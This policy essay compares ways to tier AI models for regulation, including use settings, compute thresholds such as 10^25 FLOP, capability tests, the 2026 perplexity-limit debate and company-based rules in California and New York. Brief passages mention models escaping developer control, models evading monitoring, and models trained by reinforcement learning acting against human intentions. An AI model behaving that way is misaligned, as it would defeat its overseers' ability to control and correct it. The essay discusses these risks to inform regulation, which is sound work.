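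Companies still struggle to tell what the category covers. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* criticised the draft implementing decree of September 2025 for leaving the definition unclear and the decision largely to the ministry. In November 2026, ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) described continuing confusion over who has to meet which duties. It seems a list of settings can be about as hard to apply as a list of capabilities, at least in its first year.

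Members of South Korea's parliament have also proposed a category for models. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendment bills filed within a few weeks. One, from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate individual models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the rules on high-impact AI are too general to deal with such models. Their proposal is a reason to think that classifying AI by where it is used is not enough on its own, even in a country that started with that approach.

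Laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are based more on who is affected than on where the chatbots are used. In 2025, California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064. An early version of the bill would have created a board to sort AI products for children into low, moderate, high and prohibited risk. Legislators later replaced these levels with a single rule that barred offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

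Newsom vetoed that version in October 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on minors' use of these tools. The bill based its rules on who used a system and for what, as Newsom had wanted SB 1047 to do, but he found this bill too broad. That month he signed a narrower law, SB 243. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take regular breaks.

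In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would require a special mode for minors and a guardian's consent before a service offered them emotional companionship. It would also prohibit services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would need a security assessment. A regulator can therefore combine duties that protect a particular group and apply from a service's first user with duties that start once the service becomes popular, as this draft does.

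### From a system's rating to a model's tier

All these laws rate systems or services. To sort models the same way, a regulator has to know which model each system uses. Stanford CRFM has proposed that providers of high-risk systems declare their models, which would supply that information. Suppose twelve companies register hiring tools, three register exam-marking tools and one registers a tool for asylum interviews, and all sixteen name the same model. The AI Office would then know that the model was used in three areas of Annex III.

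Turning sixteen ratings into one is harder. If a model were given the highest rating of any system built on it, one start-up's hiring tool could put an obscure model in the top tier. Counting the areas where a model is used would underrate heavy use in a single area, because a model with one tiny customer in each of eight areas would outrank a model that screened half of Europe's job applicants.

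Counting the users of high-risk systems can miss most of the people those systems affect. If fifty recruiters used a hiring tool to screen 100,000 applicants, the count would be fifty. None of the seven measures in the Stanford proposal captures the applicants. A tier based on affected people would require each provider or deployer to report how many people its system had assessed.

A model could also get a bad rating because of faults in the systems that use it. In the AlienChat case, the Chinese court blamed the app's developers because of components they had added. A regulator would need to check whether harms recur across systems that use the same model before it could reasonably hold the model's developer responsible.

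The AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but an entry does not have to name the underlying model. The AI Office could instead trace many of the links between models and high-risk systems by asking model providers for the agreements required by Article 25(4). The article's current wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

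The Omnibus postponed all of this, from the classification of Annex III systems to the written agreements, until 2 December 2027. Until then, the EU has no legally binding set of high-risk systems from which a model could take its rating. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that the standards bodies had published only one of the required standards by October 2026, after missing two deadlines in 2025.

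The database will still be incomplete in December 2027, because systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay out of the database for years, and the first entries will mostly show which models new products use. How long older systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

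Supervision will also be divided between the AI Office, which will oversee most systems whose provider also developed the model, and national authorities, which will oversee most of the others. The AI Office will know a good deal about a developer's own chatbot, but information about the same model in other companies' hiring tools will be spread across the member states. If the EU wants ratings to pass from systems to models, it should add a field for the model's name to the database before many systems are registered. So far legislators have instead cut the information the database collects, by shortening the entries for Annex III systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk.

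### Whether every model ends up in the top tier

Opponents make the more basic objection that tiers based on who is affected and where would no longer distinguish between models, because every popular model would be in the top tier. The same general-purpose model can talk to a child, rank a CV and summarise a medical record.

Something similar is already happening with AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot advertised as an assistant for everything would therefore be high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded those uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) concludes from the Commission's examples that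 it wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, argues that the user decides what to do with such a tool and so defines its intended purpose. That is a sensible description of how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The Act does address users who go beyond that purpose. For example, a company that takes a system not classified as high-risk and repurposes it for hiring can take on a provider's duties.

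Supporters of these tiers can answer the objection by basing the tier on the uses a provider promotes. A regulator can read advertisements and terms of use before anyone is harmed, and under the draft guidelines a provider can't rule out a use with one line in its terms of service if its examples or sales material encourage that use. But a careful provider can exclude hiring and medicine from every document it publishes, and people will still ask its chatbot about CVs and symptoms. A test based on marketing also works poorly for children, who use many products that companies sell to adults.

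A regulator could instead look at actual use, and put a model in the upper tier only if a large share of its use is in sensitive settings. This would distinguish a model that hospitals rely on from one that mostly writes code. However, a small share of a popular model's users can still be many people. If 1 percent of a chatbot's 100 million users ask it about their medication, that is a million people, twenty times as many as use a specialised medical tool with 50,000 users, even though all of the tool's use is sensitive. The rule would have to combine the share with the number of people, and the regulator would need usage data that providers rarely publish.

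The most convincing answer is to attach duties to each setting. A model's developer would have to test for harm to children if children used the model in significant numbers, and for bias in ranking people if employers used it for hiring. A model used everywhere would have many more duties than one used only for coding, which seems fair. The drawback is that this is hardly a system of tiers any more, and it comes close to the view that the law should classify only applications. The model's developer would still have work to do, because a company that builds a tutor on someone else's model can filter the answers but can't retrain the model to behave differently with children.

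So the objection defeats any rule that puts a model in the top tier for a single sensitive use. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a minimum number of affected people in a given setting, although such a rule is only as reliable as its data.

### Which groups count

A law that protects vulnerable people has to define who is vulnerable. Under Article 7, this depends on a person's position relative to the deployer. A surgeon applying for a mortgage may be in a weak position relative to the bank, even though surgeons would not be listed as a vulnerable group. Laws on companion chatbots use fixed categories such as minors or the elderly. These are easier to apply, but they exclude a thirty-year-old having a breakdown and include many older people who need no protection.

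Even age is difficult to use. SB 243's extra protections depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, which gives the operator a reason not to find out. A stricter rule would require age checks for everyone, which would somewhat reduce adults' privacy.

In South Korea the argument is partly about what protection means. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that provisions to support "AI-vulnerable groups" took effect on 21 July. One of the bills that 안 described would add children and teenagers to these groups and require policies to protect them from harm. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues, would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that strongly influence how employers assign tasks to workers or manage them. The EU has included the management of workers in Annex III from the start, so whether a warehouse worker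 supervised by software belongs to a protected group depends on the country.

Broad categories can also hide the people who fare worst. A tool may work well on average for women and for disabled people but still fail disabled women, so Canada's questionnaire covers how well a system performs for clients with different combinations of personal characteristics. Adding groups makes the assessment more accurate but leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes it harder to rule out chance as the cause of a difference.

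To find such failures, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. The Omnibus relaxed this restriction through the new Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It lets providers of any AI system or model use such data to detect and correct serious bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and they meet a list of safeguards. For general-purpose models outside the high-risk rules, the article permits these checks but doesn't require them, so a provider can choose not to find out how its model treats a minority.

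## The case for tiers based on computing power and capability

Most people who defend compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of harm. They see it as a way to decide which models a regulator should examine while there is still time to act on the findings. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sets out the standard version of this argument.

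### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through capability. Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors when predicting text they have not seen. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. A lower loss tends to go with greater capability, which can bring greater risk, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Heim and Koessler also expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so compute gives an early, rough idea of how much a model's mistakes could matter. But they call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

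Compute is a practical measure because it is easy to calculate and developers can estimate it before they start training. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing any trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Developers gain fairly little by evading the threshold, since cutting compute without changing their methods usually produces a weaker model, which is less of a concern. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, but Heim and Koessler expected that change to be gradual.

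Supporters of a computing-power threshold want it to require developers to tell the regulator that a model exists and to test it. A legislature could also require precautions, such as protecting the model's weights, if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. Lasting safeguards should depend on the test results. Under this approach, a company whose model is flagged unnecessarily has to do some extra paperwork and testing, whereas the regulator stays unaware of a model that the threshold misses. That favours a fairly low threshold, but only if the duties it triggers stay light.

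Heim and Koessler thought the AI Act mostly fitted this scheme. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess the model's risks, and its findings determine how it must address them. But it must report serious incidents and secure the model whatever the tests show, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not belong in the tier.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion. Heim also co-wrote it, so the two sources are not independent. The article treats a compute threshold as a filter that should come with a mechanism for updating it. It also considers how courts could use a compute figure where no law sets a threshold. In a negligence case, for instance, a very large training run might count as evidence that the developer could have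 foreseen dangerous abilities.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 also lists "compute, parameters, or scale of use" side by side. Heim and Koessler object only to making user numbers the first filter, because no one has them before release. Their position is therefore closer to Bommasani's than the public argument suggests, and the main disagreement is about whether the law has to act before people start using a model.

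### Working out a model's training compute

Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This estimate suits a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

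Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is below the AI Act's threshold. It would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 23.8 trillion tokens, and a developer can tell from its plans whether that will happen months before training ends.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Position relative to 10^25 FLOP |
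|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.26 × 10^25 | Above |
| 140 billion | 15 trillion | 1.26 × 10^25 | Above |

An outsider can check such a figure by a different method, using the number of chips and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. If a cloud company rented 10,000 of these chips to a developer for 17 weeks, they could perform at most 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 percent of their rated speed the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, close to the result for the two larger runs in the table. The cloud company could make this estimate without seeing the model or its data.

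The formula should count only the parameters used for each token, which in a "mixture-of-experts" model are a fraction of the total. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the full trillion would give a figure twenty times too high and place the model in the wrong tier.

It is harder to decide what to count after the main training run, or pre-training. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes this work in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because other companies often fine-tune a model again and someone would have to keep recalculating the total. They also thought it too small to matter, at about 1 percent of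 pre-training compute in most cases and 14 percent in the largest they knew of. Even so, a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would stay below the threshold if later training added 1 percent but exceed it if later training added 14 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, according to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler. The first model in the table could then perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, while its official compute figure hardly changed. Counting the extra operations, as the EU does, would not solve this, because the improvements add far more ability than their compute would suggest. A measure called "effective compute" is meant to adjust for such gains, but Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to calculate.

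SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, dealt with part of the problem through a separate test for fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, so the test would have caught only very large modifications.

### Risks that do not depend on the number of users

Supporters of compute and capability tiers worry mainly about two kinds of disaster. One is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The other is loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and the developer cannot stop it. Pistillo and colleagues add that more capable models may have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones, since performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly as compute grows.

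The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of misuse or loss of control, since one person could be enough to cause harm through misuse, and loss of control could begin on the developer's own computers before release. Some harm would also be impossible to undo, so a tier based on demonstrated impact could come too late. A provider can correct a chatbot that gives biased answers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

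A rule that waits for evidence of harm also works badly when the harm is rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a class of models has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. That averages a thousand deaths a year, which would justify strict rules in most industries. Yet the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.999^10, or about 99 percent. If an official started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the risk was real and a 50 percent chance that it was zero, ten years without a disaster would lower the first figure only to 49.7 percent.

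Biased answers are different in this respect. If a chatbot misleads one user in a thousand, a researcher can detect this in a few thousand conversations. A regulator can wait for evidence about common harms, because the evidence will arrive quickly and the early damage will be limited. This seems the best reason to use different rules for the two kinds of risk.

But ten years without a disaster can't show that the one-in-a-thousand estimate was right, either. The true figure might be one in a million, which would make the average one death a year. An argument that relies only on the size of a possible disaster could justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. Supporters therefore need evidence that a particular model could help cause such a disaster, and compute cannot provide it.

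### From a test result to a tier

Some of that evidence comes from tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, some companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model has such an ability, the company is supposed to add safeguards before it continues to develop or release the model.

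Turning that description into a measurement takes several decisions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 35 succeed with the model and 10 without it. The model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, which would put it over the threshold if the company had set that at 20 points.

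With groups of this size, however, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 36 points. The company must decide whether a model counts as dangerous if it might exceed the threshold or only if it probably does. A cautious rule would use the top of the range, which could put even a model with a measured effect of 10 points in the stricter tier. The developer could avoid this by paying for a larger trial, so the rule would at least reward better evidence.

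Companies currently decide for themselves where to set a capability threshold, how to test for it and how to interpret the results, and a developer that wants to release its model has an interest in being lenient on all three. For a legal tier, a regulator or an independent body would need to set the test and specify how much effort goes into it, since a model may do much better with good tools and skilled prompting. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research have also become harder to measure.

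The AI Act's upper tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a regulator needs a way to compare models overall, which a test of one danger does not provide. A capability index could do this by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such an index and uses it to estimate how much of the improvement in frontier models came from more compute and how much from better software.

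Someone still has to choose a cut-off before scores of this kind can sort models into tiers. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's internal index for four OpenAI models: 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. If these were the only models, a literal reading of the Act would put o3 alone in the upper tier. A rule that included models within ten points of the leader would add o1, and a margin of 12 points would also add GPT-4.5. A fixed threshold of 140 would include o1 and o3, and would keep them there after better models appeared. The Act does not settle which of these methods the Commission should use.

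An overall score can also hide the ability that matters. Two models might both score 140, one because it is excellent at law and languages and the other because it is excellent at virology. A regulator worried about weapons would want a separate limit for each dangerous field, and would put a model in the tier if it reached any one of them. A regulator who wanted to know how general a model was would count the fields in which it reached a minimum level. These rules can rank the same models in opposite orders, so the regulator has to decide what it wants to measure before it designs the score.

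### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by how well they predict text after pre-training, a measure that falls between compute and tested capability (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki proposed that AI companies use it to set a limit on development that they would agree among themselves. But a legislature could use the same measure to set the threshold for a tier, and much of the criticism would still apply.

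One argument for considering capability as well as compute is that compute has become less informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as in President Biden's executive order, would have missed them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who preferred perplexity to compute alone for a similar reason, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

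Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and the perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measured its models on a set of its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss on this code at about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

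Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that the many other techniques in AI mostly use the intelligence that better prediction creates. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a milestone in monitoring is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how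 much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most basic problem with using loss to classify models is that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index are more than 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

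Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, especially if a cap pushed everyone to work on other kinds of training.

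Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token that contains a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Compute is harder to manipulate this way, since a developer that uses less of it normally gives up some capability.

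Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept companies from improving pre-training, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan's objection applies less to a legal tier. A developer that crosses the threshold has to do more testing and reporting but can continue its work, so it has less reason to change its methods or disguise its results.

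Loss is also hard to compare between companies, though this problem can probably be solved. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. A company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens gets a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 1,950 gets 0.67 and appears to have passed the level that worried Pachocki. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set for the comparison.

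Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including that the limit would not cover progress outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider agreement, if a reasonable third party enforces it. Their main additional concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could then advance very quickly if it ended.

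Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure is hard to use for classifying models because it depends on how a whole company works. The same is true of the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. A law based on such figures would sort developers into tiers, so even a small model that posed no danger would carry the same duties as every other model its developer built.

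## The case for classifying applications or companies instead of models

Some people think the law should not classify models at all, whether by use, setting, computing power or capability. Some of them would classify only applications, meaning AI systems put to a particular use, such as ranking job applicants. Others would base the stricter duties on the company, regardless of which of its models causes concern.

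### The French, German and Italian position of 2023

The best-known argument for classifying applications came late in the negotiations on the AI Act, when Italy, France and Germany sent the other negotiators an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and they opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models.

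The paper still proposed one rule for all models, whatever their size or reach. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a document that explains how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. The card might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use and the results of studies on bias. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the rules and did not correct the problem.

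Much of the motive was economic. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", as The Decoder reported. Mistral AI, a French model developer, had complained about the cost of compliance. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe also asked for rules on high-risk applications only. By contrast, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM. Many such firms build products on other companies' models, so they have reason to want rules for their suppliers.

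The three governments did not get their way. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved a law with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk (Briganti, 2024). The three governments had preferred to rely on model cards, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the cards developers publish today do too little to govern what happens to an open-weight model after release.

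### A model as an input

The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract and fix a program. The story may be unsuitable for children, the contract may expose a client's secrets, and the program may have a security hole. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, conclude that rules for the model lack a common purpose. The uses share only technical properties, such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but don't correspond to any particular harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues want the law to target use cases and impact, and to rely on technical proxies sparingly.

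*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that even a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that takes almost no compute, can discriminate severely in lending or hiring. But it makes the milder recommendation that regulation apply to systems and "not just models", which would allow regulation of both.

Supporters also point out that much of the necessary law already exists. An employer that rejects applicants because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a program ranked them. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still protects the patient data that AI tools handle. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes attacking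 someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers.

Another reason open-source advocates prefer rules for applications is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what others do with it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that the maker of a web browser or word processor can't prevent every harmful use either. He warned that if developers were liable for such uses, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to release general-purpose models. He would regulate AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

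A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that no one can test before release how a model will behave with a tool that does not exist yet. It proposes continuous checks in real use, similar to how society regulates driving or medical practice. The comparison only partly supports regulating only applications, because drivers have to pass a test before they drive alone, and the law also sets safety standards for cars.

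Rules for applications can also be more burdensome than they sound. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a covered employer might have needed an assessment just to draft a job description with a chatbot. A law on uses can affect a much wider range of companies than a law on models, which affects a few developers.

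### What the builder of a product cannot fix

The main objection to regulating only applications is that the companies that build and use applications often can't find or repair a fault in the underlying model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 2,000 medical questions. A clinic that tests the model on 500 questions before adopting it has a 78 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.9995^500). If the model's developer tests it on 20,000 questions, the chance of missing the problem is less than one in 20,000.

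But the developer has to know which questions to ask, and the clinic is better placed to supply them. Wang and colleagues note that the tasks in general benchmarks often don't resemble what people do with models. This is a good argument for placing duties on both companies, rather than on the clinic alone.

Even a clinic that finds the fault may be unable to get it fixed. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on application developers, because model providers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. A small customer can threaten to leave but can hardly insist that a large provider retrain its model. If 300 products use the same faulty model, a law on applications requires 300 companies to find the fault and work around it, even though the provider could correct it once for all of them.

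Some misuse doesn't involve a regulated application. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home to plan a cyberattack is not acting as a hospital, bank or employer. Criminal law applies, but the police may not find the attacker, and the damage may already be done. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act's rules for deployers address misuse only indirectly, mainly by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, and they don't require deployers to anticipate new malicious uses of AI agents.

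A model can also be dangerous before anyone builds a product with it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a system that escapes its developer's control and one that is stolen to help make weapons. A law that covers only applications would do little about either danger. Academics who defend such laws have a stronger case on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, where an identifiable company is usually making a decision about an identifiable person.

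### Duties that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan share the doubts about classifying models, but they would regulate the companies at the frontier. They would keep some rules for models and uses, but want a company's characteristics to be the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

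Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug makers with banks. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so American regulators approve drugs one at a time. A financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it mismanages its affairs, so regulators supervise the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on how the company monitors it, updates it and protects it against attack.

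A rule for individual models can miss risks that come from the rest of the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold, and get abilities that none of them has alone. It might also use a powerful model to help discover a much more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with far less compute. Under a threshold for models, someone has to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status, a decision that a threshold for companies makes unnecessary.

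Classifying companies could also make reporting simpler. Developers update models constantly, and a law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of their models, and report major decisions in between. They also argue that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. With a trigger based on research spending, running fewer safety tests would lower a company's total only by the cost of the tests.

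A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in corporate, labour and banking law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They don't settle what duties companies should have, but their options range from publishing safety information to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. The American government is now considering another version of company-based regulation. Lawfare reports that, under the proposal, a self-regulatory body supervised by a government agency would set legally binding rules for every frontier developer.

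### How California and New York combine revenue with computing power

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its compute test first. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same tests in almost the same words.

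Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments and report regularly on the dangers of using their models internally. New York's main penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore their duties.

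California and New York both considered other tests first. California's SB 53 originally relied on compute alone. The California Assembly Privacy Committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents. An earlier analysis by the committee says the revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. New York's original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says the state looked at spending because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue.

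That choice can change which companies have the heavier duties, as four invented developers show.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue last year | AI research spending last year | Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Under the $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | $6 billion | Large frontier developer | Inside |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Inside |
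| Bank that trains small models | 10^22 | $90 billion | $200 million | Outside | Outside |
| Maker of a popular open-weight model | 8 × 10^24 | $20 million | $80 million | Outside | Outside |

The start-up can train a model about as powerful as the established company's and still have only the lighter duties in California and New York. The revenue test also lags behind growth. A frontier developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029.

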